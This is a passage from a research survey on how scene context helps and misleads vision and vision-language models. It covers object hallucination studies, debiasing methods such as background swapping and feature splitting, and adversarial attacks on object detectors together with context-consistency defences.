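Most of the drop therefore occurred even when the new object suited the scene. Editing alone doesn't explain the drop, because new objects of the original kind caused none. However, the other replacements came from a different list of objects, and some may have been less familiar or harder to paint. The scoring was also strict about names, so "truck" counted as wrong for a car. The 10-point difference between well-fitting and badly fitting replacements is a better estimate of context's effect than the full 40 points.

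Merlo and colleagues also added random noise to parts of the pictures. Noise on the surroundings made objects that didn't fit the scene easier for the models to name, and more noise helped more, which is good evidence that the surroundings had been misleading the models. Moderate noise on the object instead cut accuracy to about 50 percent for the original objects and to nearly zero for their replacements, because a model can use a desk to guess a hidden laptop but not a hidden ham.

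Under Bayes' rule, context should count for more when an object is hard to see, so the models' use of context was partly sensible. However, moderate noise on the surroundings also helped the models identify objects that fitted the scene, perhaps because it made the marked region easier to find.

To check that editing hadn't caused these patterns, the researchers tested the smallest model, LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B, on VISIONS, a collection of 1,136 unedited indoor photographs in which people had placed objects in suitable and unsuitable rooms. In both collections, the model's names for objects were less closely related to the scene when the object was out of place. The model also gave out-of-place objects more attention, meaning that their part of the picture had more weight when it generated the name. It did so even when the name was wrong, so detecting that something is unusual evidently isn't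 enough to identify it.

### What one object suggests about the scene

The same associations also work in reverse, from object to scene. In *Contextual Inference from Single Objects in Vision-Language Models*, Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2026) greyed out everything in each image except one object and asked two models which of eight kinds of scene it came from, including kitchens, bedrooms, forests and coasts. They tested 2,392 pairs of objects and scenes. Random guessing would be right 12.5 percent of the time.

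| Task and picture | LLaVA 1.5-13B | InternVL3.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Name the scene, full picture | 96.2% | 97.0% |
| Name the scene, object only | 58.6% | 53.4% |
| Indoors or outdoors, object only | 93.8% | 85.0% |
| Name the object, full picture | 62% | 91% |
| Name the object, object only | 71% | 76% |

If any scene in which the object had appeared counted as correct, both models' accuracy at identifying the scene from the object alone rose to about 85 percent. Many of the wrong answers were therefore reasonable guesses, such as a bedroom for a lamp that was in a living room.

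Vilas and colleagues measured how strongly each object indicated its scene in two ways. Frequency is P(object | scene), the share of pictures of the scene that contain the object. Specificity is P(scene | object), the share of pictures of the object that show the scene. If 90 of 100 kitchen pictures contain a chair, but only 90 of 900 pictures with chairs show kitchens, the chair's frequency is 0.9 and its specificity is 0.1. Frequency, specificity and the object's size all predicted whether the models named the scene correctly. Specificity had the largest effect, as one would expect if the models had learned which objects distinguish one scene from another.

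When LLaVA misidentified the object, it still named the right scene 41.8 percent of the time, and InternVL did so 31.0 percent of the time. The features that suggest a kitchen evidently differ somewhat from those that identify a particular pan.

The last two rows of the table show that context can help one model and hinder another. Removing the background raised LLaVA's object-naming score by 9 points but lowered InternVL's by 15. The test should have favoured models that use context, because the seven wrong options for each object were typical of the seven other scenes. A model that recognised a kitchen could often have chosen the right answer without using the object's appearance. This may partly explain InternVL's high score with the full picture, though LLaVA recognised the scenes almost as well and didn't benefit in the same way.

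### Correlations found in everyday questions

ORIC and COOCo start with unusual pairings and look for errors. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, started with errors and looked for the cues behind them. They gave GPT-4o 55,911 multiple-choice questions about pictures from existing tests, and it got 11,225 wrong. They then narrowed these down:

1. GPT-4o judged which errors a misleading cue could explain, leaving 1,717.
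2. People reviewed these and accepted 194.
3. For each of the 194, an image generator made ten pictures with the cue and ten without it. The correct answer was the same in all of them.
4. The researchers kept a case if at least one of three models was at least 30 percentage points less accurate when the cue was present. This left 124.

Objects that often appear together accounted for 33.1 percent of the 124 correlations. In one example, a model concluded that a person walking with ski poles was skiing. In the largest category, at 37.1 percent, the most prominent thing in the picture distracted the model. Misleading backgrounds, such as a lake that made a model describe a dry person as wet, accounted for less than 28 percent, because that share also includes errors from material and from visual resemblance.

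The 124 cases are 1.1 percent of GPT-4o's errors, but this doesn't show how common such errors are, because many questions in the source tests weren't about naming objects and the filtering probably removed real cases as well as doubtful ones.

On the 124 original questions, all 15 models that Yang and colleagues tested scored below the 40.7 percent expected from guessing. The best reached 37.9 percent, and OpenAI's o3 reached 29.0 percent. These scores need careful interpretation because the questions came from GPT-4o's mistakes and each included a tempting wrong answer, so they were bound to be difficult. On the generated pictures with the misleading cue, o3 scored 50.0 percent, compared with 85.5 percent on ordinary questions from the same sources.

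GPT-4o's accuracy on the original questions rose from 16.1 to 41.9 percent when the researchers told it to describe possible misleading cues and then answer without relying on them. Asking it only to reason step by step raised its accuracy to 25.0 percent.

Yang and colleagues then trained two models on some of the correlations and tested them on others. The table gives percent accuracy for Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

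| Training | Original questions, unseen correlations | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 | 81.2 |
| Original questions | 45.6 | 81.4 |
| Generated pictures with misleading cues | 78.4 | 67.2 |
| Generated pictures and ordinary questions | 64.8 | 74.5 |

The large gain did transfer to unseen correlations, but accuracy on ordinary questions fell by 14 points. Llama-3.2-11B showed the same pattern, rising from 41.6 to 80.0 percent on unseen correlations and falling from 73.4 to 56.8 percent on ordinary questions. Yang and colleagues suggest that the models learned to avoid shortcuts in general, and that some of their earlier accuracy on ordinary questions had depended on shortcuts.

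Another explanation is that the models learned to reject the answer a cue suggests, because that answer was wrong in every training picture with a misleading cue. Such a model would do well on new misleading pictures but badly on ordinary ones, where the suggested answer is usually right. Testing the trained models on pictures in which the same cues point to the correct answer could separate the two explanations.

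### Invented objects

Vision-language models sometimes describe objects that aren't in the picture, which researchers call object hallucination. When the scene suggests the object, this is the same error as an object detector's false detection. *HII-DPO* (2026) gives the examples of a model mentioning a sink after "kitchen" or a keyboard after "office". It also tested models on pictures with objects removed, and their answers still followed the remaining scene.

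A model that writes sentences about pictures can learn these associations from images or from text. It chooses each word based on the picture and the words so far, so "kitchen" can make "sink" more likely because sinks appear in photographs of kitchens or because the two words appear together in text. In the second case, the picture needn't contribute to the choice. Researchers disagree about which part of the model is mainly responsible for these associations.

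Ren, Yu and colleagues (2026) conclude in *NoLan* that LLaVA-1.5's image encoder registers correctly whether an object is there, and that the model's language part then overrides it. They collected questions from POPE that the model had answered wrongly, and tested whether the encoder, which comes from CLIP, could answer them alone by matching each picture to the object's name. The encoder was right in 83.0 percent of cases, with a precision of 83.7 percent and a recall of 98.3 percent.

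Their figures don't support that conclusion for absent objects. Let p be the share of these questions in which the object was present. The encoder missed the object in 0.017p of the questions and wrongly reported one in 0.983p × (1/0.837 − 1), or 0.191p, so its accuracy was 1 − 0.208p. This equals 0.830 when p is about 0.82. For 100 of LLaVA's failures, the results would be roughly as follows:

| | Encoder reports the object | Encoder reports no object |
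|---|---|---|
| Object present | 80.3 | 1.4 |
| Object absent | 15.6 | 2.7 |

About 82 percent of the failures were therefore objects that LLaVA had missed, and the rest were objects it had reported that were not in the image. The experiment is good evidence that LLaVA can miss an object that its encoder has detected. But when LLaVA reported an absent object, the encoder was right only about 15 percent of the time.

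Ren and colleagues also compared LLaVA's answers with those its language part gave without the picture. They measured the difference between the two sets of probabilities, p and q, with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(p ‖ q) = Σ p × log(p / q)

It is zero when the two are identical. It averaged 1.20 for correct answers and 0.46 for wrong ones, so the picture had changed the wrong answers less. This is equally consistent with a language part that ignores good visual evidence and with an encoder that supplied weak evidence, in which case the answer should come from a prior.

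A correction based on this comparison improved the answers. Its simplest form doubles each word's score with the picture and subtracts its score without it, which favours words that the picture makes more likely. A more elaborate version adjusts the correction for each word. With this approach, accuracy on POPE rose by up to 6.45 points for LLaVA-1.5 and 7.21 for Qwen-VL. Language priors therefore probably cause some of the errors, even if the encoder contributes to others.

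Other researchers attribute more of the problem to the encoder. *SHIELD* (2025) argues that encoders give too much weight to common visual patterns and may represent objects that were frequent in training even when they are absent from the picture. *SDCD* (2026) links invented objects to encoders that rely on local texture when they lack reliable information about overall shape.

Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, looked inside five models as they answered questions about absent objects that often appear with the things in the picture. The models wrongly reported 12.6 to 15.9 percent of them. The researchers disrupted the visual input with noise, then restored one internal component at a time to the state it had with the clean picture. They calculated each component's effect as

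effect = Δ_restored − Δ_disrupted

where Δ is the score of the correct answer minus the score of the wrong one. If restoring a component raises Δ from 0 to 2, for example, its effect is 2 in favour of the correct answer.

One group of components usually carried visual evidence for the correct answer. When a model answered correctly, 61 to 83 percent of these components' effects favoured the correct answer. When it named an object that was not there, only 21 to 33 percent did, and on average the components favoured the nonexistent object. This suggests that the visual evidence itself was wrong, because these components should still have favoured the correct answer if the language part had simply overridden correct visual evidence.

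This result isn't decisive. Liu and colleagues chose these components because they had larger effects when the answer was correct, so the selection itself would produce a drop in the other cases. Restoring part of a calculation that ended in a wrong answer is also likely to push the model back towards that answer. The researchers found another group of components that contributed to the errors, and suppressing them reduced invented objects by up to 76 percent while lowering accuracy by no more than 2 points. Together, these studies suggest that visual and language associations both contribute, but they don't show how much of the error comes from each.

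### The strongest models of 2026

A limited search found no results on ORIC, COOCo or SpuriVerse for the strongest models of 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. The most recent proprietary model in the three studies is GPT-5, from August 2025. *Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (2026) reports low scores on pictures that contradict common sense, but its models include GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which are older than GPT-5. These results don't establish whether newer models have the same error rates or have solved the problem.

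*MissingBench-Verified* (2026) ran a related test on somewhat newer models, using pictures edited to remove an essential part of an object. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 93.2 percent on the original pictures to 57.6 percent on the edited ones, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's fell from 98.3 to 44.1 percent. The much older GPT-4o scored 58.5 percent on the edited pictures, and additional reasoning didn't reliably prevent the errors. This shows that expectations can still mislead recent models, although here the expectations came from the rest of the object, not from the scene.

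*Fine-Grained Multi Image Object Hallucination Benchmark* (2026) tested models with questions about objects across several pictures. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 64.4 percent and GPT-5 scored 63.1 percent. Keeping track of several pictures is difficult in itself, so these scores are weak evidence about the effect of context.

More encouraging evidence comes from *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors* (2026), which compared descriptions of pictures by older and newer models. The newer ones seldom left out relevant things that they had recognised, and the Gemini model invented no objects. But a model that describes a picture freely can leave out anything uncertain, whereas in ORIC it must answer a direct question about the missing ball.

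## Whether reliance can be reduced without losing the benefit

A model that ignored an object's surroundings only when they were misleading would largely settle the disagreement over whether context is a fault or a prior. It would still use a desk to recognise a blurred keyboard, but it would also recognise a boat on a trailer on a motorway. Researchers have tried to get closer to this by changing the training pictures, the training objective, the features that a model computes, or the way it combines an object with its scene. They often report large gains in unusual surroundings, but less often measure any loss of accuracy in ordinary ones.

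### Waterbirds and worst-group accuracy

A standard test for these methods is Waterbirds, the set of pasted birds that Tsoy and Konstantinov also used. A classifier has to label each bird as a waterbird or a landbird. According to *ExMap* (2024), the birds come from a collection of labelled photographs and the backgrounds come from Places, with oceans or lakes for water and bamboo or broadleaf forests for land. In the training set, 95 percent of the birds are on a matching background, while the test set is more balanced.

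The two kinds of bird and two kinds of background form four groups. Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, give their sizes in the training set: 3,498 landbirds on land, 184 landbirds on water, 56 waterbirds on land and 1,057 waterbirds on water. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest of the four accuracies:

WGA = min(A₁, A₂, A₃, A₄)

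Suppose a classifier is right about 99 percent of the birds in the two large groups and 60 percent in the two small ones. Its average accuracy is 97 percent if each group is weighted by its share of the training set, and 79.5 percent if all four are weighted equally. Its worst-group accuracy is 60 percent. Roder and Schweighofer note that papers commonly report the average weighted by group size, in which the failure on the small groups barely shows.

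Worst-group accuracy also shows very little about how much accuracy a method loses on objects in their usual surroundings. A method could lower accuracy on ducks on lakes from 99 to 93 percent and still get a better score, as long as some other group improved but remained the worst.

### Changing the training pictures

The simplest way to weaken the link between object and scene is to paste objects into other photographs and train on the results. Dvornik, Mairal and Schmid (2018), in *Modeling Visual Context is Key to Augmenting Object Detection Datasets*, found that this made a detector worse unless the objects went into suitable places. They trained a second network to find such places. *On the Importance of Visual Context for Data Augmentation in Scene Understanding* (2018) describes the procedure:

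1. Generate 200 candidate boxes that cover the photograph.
2. For each box, crop the area around it and blank out the inside.
3. Have the second network predict from the remaining pixels which class of object, if any, belongs in the gap.
4. Choose at most two objects that fit boxes with confident predictions, then resize them and blend them in.

With this guidance, average precision improved significantly when there were few labelled examples. Both versions contained pasted objects, so the editing alone doesn't explain why random placement did worse. But guided placement gives the detector more examples of objects where they usually appear, which makes better use of context without obviously reducing reliance on it. *ContextShift*'s retraining had nearly the opposite aim, and it improved results on ordinary photographs but barely helped with objects on new backgrounds.

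Roder and Schweighofer's method, AutoBackSwap, separates the object in each training picture from its background and pastes it onto a background from a randomly chosen class. A small network learns to mark which patches contain the object, and a second network fills the hole left in the background. For the Waterbirds dataset, the first network needed only 287 pictures with hand-marked patches, about 5 percent of the training data.

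Classifiers were trained once on all of Waterbirds and once without its two small groups, which left only birds on matching backgrounds. Each table cell gives worst-group accuracy, then overall accuracy, in percent.

| Method | All four groups | Without the small groups |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.9 / 93.6 | 33.4 / 68.4 |
| Group DRO, which minimises the loss of the worst group | 82.2 / 94.8 | 27.6 / 65.3 |
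| DFR, which retrains the last layer on balanced groups | 90.7 / 94.3 | 15.1 / 60.1 |
| An earlier method using exact outlines of the birds | 85.7 / 95.7 | 79.1 / 91.4 |
| AutoBackSwap | about 93 / 95.0 | 92.2 / 95.1 |

Group DRO and DFR depend on examples that break the usual pairing, so they fail when there are none. AutoBackSwap creates such examples itself and doesn't need a good image generator to do it, since filling the hole with the picture's average colour lowered worst-group accuracy by only about 2 points.

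The results depend more on how the object is marked. They fell sharply when the marked area included only patches entirely inside the bird, probably because pieces of the bird then remained in the background. *ForAug* (2025), which recombines objects and backgrounds from ImageNet, involves a similar choice between masks that cover the whole object and masks that leave clues to its class behind. Separating objects from backgrounds for all of ImageNet took just under 30 hours, but the output can be reused for every later training run.

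It is unclear how much accuracy, if any, AutoBackSwap loses on objects in their usual surroundings. It raised overall accuracy on Waterbirds, but about half of the test birds are on mismatched backgrounds, so a gain on those could hide a loss on the others. The test also includes few small or blurred objects, on which a classifier trained to ignore backgrounds would probably lose the most accuracy.

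### Changing the training objective

In 2020, Singh, Mahajan and colleagues, in *Don’t Judge an Object by Its Context*, tried to keep the benefit of context explicitly. They worked with classifiers that give every class in a photograph its own score, and began by finding the classes that depended most on a companion. For a class b and a possible companion z, they calculated

bias(b, z) = (average confidence in b when z is present) / (average confidence in b when z is absent)

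using only photographs that contain b. If a classifier's confidence in "skis" averages 0.8 with a person in the picture and 0.2 without one, the bias is 4. For each class, they took the companion with the highest ratio among those that appeared with it reasonably often, then kept the 20 most biased pairs. Skis and people were an extreme case. In COCO-Stuff, a version of COCO with extra labels, 2,209 photographs showed both and only 29 showed skis alone.

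Their main method, feature splitting, randomly divides the features in the network's last layer into two halves, xₒ and xₛ, each with its own weights:

score = Wₒ · xₒ + Wₛ · xₛ

When skis appear with a person, training adjusts both sets of weights as usual. When skis appear alone, the program replaces xₛ with its recent average and leaves Wₛ unchanged, so the network can improve only through the first half. These rare photographs also count for more, by a factor equal to the square root of the imbalance, which for skis is √(2209/29), or about 8.7. After training, the classifier uses both halves for every photograph.

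The table gives mean average precision for the 20 classes, tested without and with their usual companions.

| Training method | Companion absent | Companion present |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 24.5 | 66.2 |
| Remove photographs that show both | 28.4 | 28.7 |
| Count photographs of the object alone ten times | 30.4 | 60.8 |
| Penalise overlap between the regions used for object and companion | 26.4 | 64.9 |
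| Feature splitting | 28.8 | 66.0 |

Removing the usual pairings caused by far the largest loss. It gained 3.9 points on pictures without the object's usual companion but lost 37.5 on pictures with it, partly because it discarded so many training pictures. Extra weighting produced the largest gain without the companion but lost 5.4 points with it. Feature splitting gained 4.3 points without the companion and lost only 0.2 with it, and the 60 other classes of object also lost about 0.2 points. Its gain was uneven, with skis improving by 24.2 points and skateboards by 19.5.

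Even so, the score remained 37 points lower without the companion than with it. Context accounts for only part of that difference. Singh and colleagues observe that skateboards without riders appear from more varied viewpoints, and average precision also tends to be lower when a test set has few photographs of the object. But there is no sign that feature splitting came close to solving the problem.

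The improvement carried over to some unedited photographs of odd combinations, such as a cat on a skateboard. On UnRel, a collection of such photographs, mean average precision rose from 42.0 to 52.1 without further training, although only three classes were suitable for the test. The method handles one companion per class and needs at least a few photographs without it. It also needs labels for the companion, so it cannot help with unlabeled scenes or objects.

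### Changing the representation

Zaazou and Thomas (2026), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, tried to remove the background from the vector, or list of numbers, that a vision-language model's image encoder produces for a picture. They found that the vector for a composite image is close to the sum of the vectors for its object and its background. The average similarity in direction between the composite's vector and that sum, where 1 means identical, was 0.91 for SigLIP2 and 0.82 for CLIP, compared with 0.72 for a similar network trained on ImageNet labels.

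If the parts simply add, averaging can isolate the object. Suppose a vector has two numbers, the first from the bird and the second from the scene. A duck on a lake gives (3, 2) and the same duck in a forest gives (3, −2), so their average is (3, 0). Zaazou and Thomas pasted each object onto many random backgrounds and averaged the resulting vectors to get a target, a. They then retrained the encoder to produce that target whatever the background, by minimising

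loss = 1 − cosine(f(x), a)

where f(x) is the encoder's vector for a new composite image x. This doesn't delete a particular "background direction" from the vectors. It changes the whole encoder so that backgrounds have less effect on its output.

They next trained a simple classifier on the encoder's features, using a version of Waterbirds in which every training bird had a matching background. With CLIP, worst-group accuracy rose from 24.5 to 91.8 percent. With only 50 cut-out birds, it came within 3 points of the full result. Using rectangular boxes instead of exact outlines reduced worst-group accuracy to 82.5 percent.

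Zaazou and Thomas also measured what the encoder had lost, by having CLIP match photographs of scenes to their names before and after retraining.

| Subject of the photograph | Original CLIP | Retrained CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 76% | 94% |
| Waterbird | 68% | 75% |
| Classroom | 93% | 0% |
| Ocean | 81% | 1% |
| Castle | 76% | 38% |
| Windmill | 97% | 70% |
| Average of all 24 scenes tested | 89% | 27% |

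The retrained encoder is better at recognising birds but almost useless for many scenes. Zaazou and Thomas consider this loss acceptable for camera traps and medical scans, but not for driving, where a red octagon is a stop sign only in a traffic scene. When they then trained the entire encoder on the biased Waterbirds pictures, its worst-group accuracy dropped sharply, so they recommend leaving the encoder fixed.

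### From Waterbirds to photographs

Training on images of pasted birds prepares a model for Waterbirds, which tests it on the same kind of picture. Zaazou and Thomas also took their birds and scenes from the two collections used to build Waterbirds. To find out how much training on composites helped, they trained a control on the same images with ordinary labels. Its worst-group accuracy was 71.4 percent, compared with 24.5 for the original encoder and 91.8 for their method. More than two-thirds of the gain was therefore possible without their new objective, although the labels gave the control an advantage by identifying which birds were waterbirds.

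Waterbirds is simple in other ways. It has two classes and two kinds of background, and Lynch and colleagues cite a finding that balancing the number of pictures in each class removes most of its difficulty. They report that Group DRO reaches 90.5 percent worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, but no method they tested exceeded 70 percent on the hardest part of their own dog-breed benchmark.

Nobody labels the misleading cues in real photographs in advance, and they are more varied than those in Waterbirds, a dataset that pastes birds onto land or water backgrounds. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Multi-modal Models during Fine-tuning* (2023) found that a CLIP model relied on babies to recognise pacifiers, with a difference in accuracy of 62.1 points, and on cans to recognise can openers, with a difference of 45.2. Swapping forest backgrounds for lakes would not reduce either dependence.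 *SpurLens* (2025) adds that Waterbirds introduces a strong cue during training, whereas models that answer questions about pictures have already learned their associations. It also says that these models may make errors on Waterbirds because the composite images look artificial.

Zaazou and Thomas also tested their method on unedited photographs. It raised SigLIP2's worst-group accuracy at distinguishing bramblings from bulbuls in CounterAnimal from 36.3 to 56.7 percent. In another collection, NICO++, they trained a classifier on photographs in which every car was on grass and every truck was by water. Using their encoder instead of the original CLIP raised worst-group accuracy by 30 points, even though the encoder's earlier retraining had included no trucks. Both gains were much smaller than the 67 points gained on Waterbirds. AutoBackSwap has less support on unedited photographs, because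 Roder and Schweighofer's three main benchmarks all consist of composite or generated pictures.

### Combining the crop with the whole image

All these methods change what a model learns. Janouskova and colleagues instead left the model alone and ran it twice, on the object and on the whole photograph. Their method works as follows:

1. A detector, OWLv2, proposes boxes around possible objects without naming them. Each box has an objectness score, w, for how likely it is to contain an object. The method keeps the box with the highest score, w₁, and any others above 0.2.
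2. The classifier labels the crop inside each box, with a confidence p.
3. The method selects the crop with the highest value of w × p. This favours crops that are both clearly an object and clearly one of the known classes.
4. The same classifier labels the whole image, with a confidence p_F. The whole image has no box, so it borrows the highest objectness score, w₁.
5. If w × p for the selected crop is greater than w₁ × p_F, the crop's label is the answer. Otherwise, the whole image's label is.

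Take an invented photograph of a boat on a trailer on the motorway.

| Part of the photograph | Objectness | Label and confidence | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crop of the boat | 0.6 | Boat, 0.8 | 0.48 |
| Crop of a road sign | 0.3 | Street sign, 0.9 | 0.27 |
| Whole image | 0.6 (borrowed) | Lorry, 0.7 | 0.42 |

The boat scores higher than the road sign and then higher than the whole image, so the answer is "boat". If fog lowered the classifier's confidence in the cropped boat to 0.5, the boat's product would be 0.30 and the answer would be "lorry". That would be wrong here, but the same rule would give the right answer for a boat in fog on a lake, where the whole image would suggest "boat".

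Here the boat has the highest objectness score, so the comparison depends on which label has the higher confidence. The rule does not separately check whether context is misleading. If the classifier had been 95 percent confident that the whole image showed a lorry, the product would have been 0.57 and the rule would have chosen "lorry", even though the boat was in plain view.

Janouskova and colleagues tested the method, which they call fusion, on three models without retraining them. Each cell gives percent accuracy for the whole image, the crop and the fusion of the two. EVA-02 is a much larger classifier than ConvNeXt.

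| Test photographs | ConvNeXt | SigLIP2 | EVA-02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation set | 82.4 / 82.2 / 83.4 | 82.1 / 77.2 / 82.4 | 90.1 / 88.6 / 89.3 |
| Hard ImageNet | 81.3 / 76.4 / 81.3 | 74.4 / 57.3 / 73.1 | 90.0 / 86.1 / 87.3 |
| CounterAnimal, common surroundings | 87.3 / 89.2 / 90.0 | 92.0 / 91.0 / 92.6 | 94.1 / 91.7 / 93.9 |
| CounterAnimal, rare surroundings | 71.6 / 77.6 / 77.7 | 82.4 / 83.0 / 84.3 | 85.9 / 83.7 / 86.0 |
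| ObjectNet | 25.7 / 39.3 / 37.9 | 60.7 / 59.4 / 64.0 | 57.5 / 61.9 / 61.6 |
| ImageNet-A | 10.4 / 30.0 / 25.6 | 60.9 / 64.6 / 65.9 | 67.1 / 67.3 / 69.5 |

For ConvNeXt and SigLIP2, fusion did better than the whole image on almost every dataset, including ordinary ImageNet. The exception was Hard ImageNet, where ConvNeXt gained nothing and SigLIP2 lost 1.3 points. EVA-02 lost 0.8 points on ordinary ImageNet and 2.7 on Hard ImageNet, but gained on other datasets.

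Janouskova and colleagues acknowledge that combining two predictions often helps by itself, so not all of the improvement comes from better use of context. On ObjectNet, ConvNeXt gained almost as much from a plain centre crop as from finding the object. On ImageNet-A, a centre crop reached only 13.8 percent accuracy, so finding the object made a real difference.

Fusion can also bring back errors that cropping had removed. On Lynch and colleagues' dog breeds, a ConvNeXt trained on whole pictures was 37.9 percent accurate and one trained on crops was 94.3 percent accurate. Fusing the two models gave only 83.0 percent, because the whole-image model was often confidently wrong. Fusion did better with fungi, where the background is informative. It raised ConvNeXt's accuracy to 48.2 percent, compared with 47.6 for whole images and 45.0 for crops. But Janouskova and colleagues had used validation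 photographs to adjust the balance between object and context for the fungi, giving the whole image a weight of 1 instead of w₁.

Learning how to combine the two predictions could help when the test photographs resembled the training ones, but the benefit did not carry over reliably to other collections. The fixed rule is safer in that respect, but it requires running a detector and several passes of the classifier for each photograph.

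### Removing the trade-off or moving it

A method can improve accuracy in both usual and unusual surroundings only if the original model was making avoidable errors, either by giving the scene too much weight or by recognising the object poorly. ConvNeXt evidently made many such errors, so fusion helped it in both settings. EVA-02 had fewer to correct, and fusion mostly exchanged one kind of error for another. By the break-even calculation, fusion would be worth using on EVA-02 if more than about 16 percent of the photographs resembled ObjectNet's and the rest resembled ImageNet's.

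Better localisation might improve that trade-off. When Janouskova and colleagues used the correct label to help find the object, fusion raised EVA-02's accuracy on ImageNet to 90.3 percent, slightly above its score on whole images. This is an optimistic upper limit, because the label also helps to select the right object in a picture that contains several.

Among the methods whose drawbacks have been measured, feature splitting comes closest to reducing reliance on context without losing the benefit, but it left most of the difference in performance between usual and unusual surroundings. Zaazou and Thomas's encoder removed far more of the background's influence but lost most of its ability to recognise scenes. None of the methods can do much when the object itself is unclear, like the blurred drill in the bathroom, because any rule that labels more of those drills correctly will mislabel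 more hair dryers.

Information from outside the picture can help with such cases. Janouskova and colleagues used the recorded habitat of each fungus specimen to adjust the species probabilities from a classifier of cropped images, which raised accuracy from 44.0 to 48.2 percent. The same information raised the accuracy of a whole-image classifier from 43.5 to 47.3 percent, a slightly smaller gain, perhaps because the background had already supplied some of it. Because the habitat prior is separate from the classifier, someone who moves the system to a new place can replace the prior without retraining the classifier.

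## Whether context helps against deliberate attack

An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered so that a model misclassifies it. The change may be digital noise too faint for people to notice, or something physical, such as stickers on a road sign. If stickers make a detector label a stop sign as a speed limit sign, a stop line and zebra crossing in the picture could still reveal the attack, because they seldom accompany a speed limit sign. Researchers call a test for such mismatches a context-consistency check.

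An attacker may also want to hide an object or make the detector report one that isn't there. Context checks have been much better at catching some of these attacks than others.

### Learning what normal surroundings look like

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Connecting the Dots*, built a check for Faster R-CNN, which first proposes regions that may contain objects and then classifies each one. It works as follows:

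1. Connect every proposed region to the other regions and to the scene as a whole. A network passes information along these connections and updates the features of each region.
2. Record the region's own features, together with the values that controlled how much information it took from elsewhere. This record is the region's context profile.
3. For each class, train an autoencoder on profiles from unaltered photographs. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input into fewer numbers and then tries to rebuild it, which it does well only for inputs like those in its training set.
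4. When the detector labels a new region, give the region's profile to the autoencoder for that class. If the rebuilt profile differs from the original by more than a set amount, raise an alarm.

The mislabelled stop sign would go to the autoencoder for speed limit signs. That autoencoder has rarely or never trained on a profile that includes a zebra crossing, so its reconstruction error should be large. A background autoencoder checks the regions where the detector found nothing, in case an attack has hidden an object there.

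Li and colleagues tested the check on PASCAL VOC and COCO against attacks that change an object's label, hide an object or invent one, each produced once with digital noise and once with simulated stickers. They scored it by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen attacked region has a larger reconstruction error than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect check scores 1. Each cell below gives the AUC for a version that used only the region's own features, then for the full check.

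| Attack | PASCAL VOC | COCO |
|---|---|---|
| Changed label, noise | 0.866 / 0.938 | 0.901 / 0.959 |
| Hidden object, noise | 0.976 / 0.981 | 0.976 / 0.984 |
| Invented object, noise | 0.828 / 0.869 | 0.810 / 0.886 |
| Changed label, stickers | 0.947 / 0.973 | 0.972 / 0.989 |
| Hidden object, stickers | 0.964 / 0.976 | 0.954 / 0.968 |
| Invented object, stickers | 0.927 / 0.970 | 0.971 / 0.989 |

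The full check scored above 0.95 in nine of the twelve tests. FeatureSqueeze, an existing defence that ignores context and compares a model's output before and after simplifying the picture, scored between 0.54 and 0.78.

It is less clear how much of this success comes from context. Adding the explicit connections raised the AUC by only 0.005 to 0.076. This comparison understates how much the surroundings contribute, because the region's own features already contain some information about the rest of the image. But the check can also succeed without the surroundings, because an attacked stop sign may not match the autoencoder's model of a speed limit sign. It also works better when overlapping regions of the same object receive conflicting labels. A simpler check based on co-occurrence scored only 0.55 to 0.81 on changed labels.

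The COCO results cover 11 of the 80 classes because the others had too few profiles for training. The simulated attacker knew everything about the detector but did not design the attacks to get past the check.

### Checking only the list of labels

Yin, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Exploiting Multi-Object Relationships for Detecting Adversarial Attacks in Complex Scenes*, built a check that works with any detector because it receives no pixels. Its input is the list of detected classes, with each object's position reduced to one of nine cells in a grid. A language model, trained on the labels that people gave to ordinary photographs, hides one object at a time and estimates how well it fits the rest of the list. The worst fit determines the score for the whole picture:

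score = minᵢ f(cᵢ | all the other objects)

Here cᵢ is the class and position of object i, and f is the language model's confidence in it. If a street scene contains a bus, a car and a traffic light, with confidences of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.3, the score is the lowest of the three, 0.3. If an attack changes "bus" to "boat", and the model's confidence in a boat there is 0.01, the score drops to 0.01 or less.

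For changed labels and invented objects, the AUC was between 0.84 and 0.90. For hidden objects, it was 0.74 on PASCAL VOC and 0.55 on COCO, which is little better than guessing. COCO photographs tend to contain many objects, so a list with one missing usually still looks normal. Yin and colleagues excluded photographs with a single object because there would be nothing to compare it with.

They acknowledge that the check misses plausible changes, such as from a bus to a car, but argue that these do less harm because a self-driving car would avoid hitting either. That argument is reasonable for a bus and a car, but it doesn't cover an attack that hides a pedestrian, because a street with no pedestrian is also plausible.

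### Attacks that keep the scene plausible

A wrong label can pass a context-consistency check because the check only tests whether the label is plausible. *ADC* (2021) reports attacks designed to both mislead the detector and pass the check. On PASCAL VOC and COCO, they misled the detector more than 85 percent of the time in most cases, and passed then-recent context checks more than 80 percent of the time in most cases. The paper concludes that modelling context robustly is still an open problem.

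An attacker may not need access to the context check. *Zero-Query Transfer Attacks on Context-Aware Object Detectors* (2022) shows that an attacker can choose a set of labels that looks consistent using only a table of how often classes appear together. Anyone can compile such a table from a public collection of photographs.

A context check relies on the prior in Bayes' rule, so it provides no evidence against a label that is likely in the scene. It still limits the attacker's choice of labels, since it would probably flag a stop sign labeled as a boat. That limit is less useful if a plausible label would serve the attacker's purpose, and an attacker can often hide an object without using an implausible label.

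### Attacks from outside the object

Attackers can also exploit a detector's use of an object's surroundings. In *Role of Spatial Context in Adversarial Robustness for Object Detection*, Saha, Subramanya and colleagues (2019) put a patch in the top left corner of photographs. The patch was designed to stop YOLOv2, a detector that processes the whole image in one pass, from reporting a chosen class of object. It covered less than 6 percent of the picture and didn't touch any object of that class.

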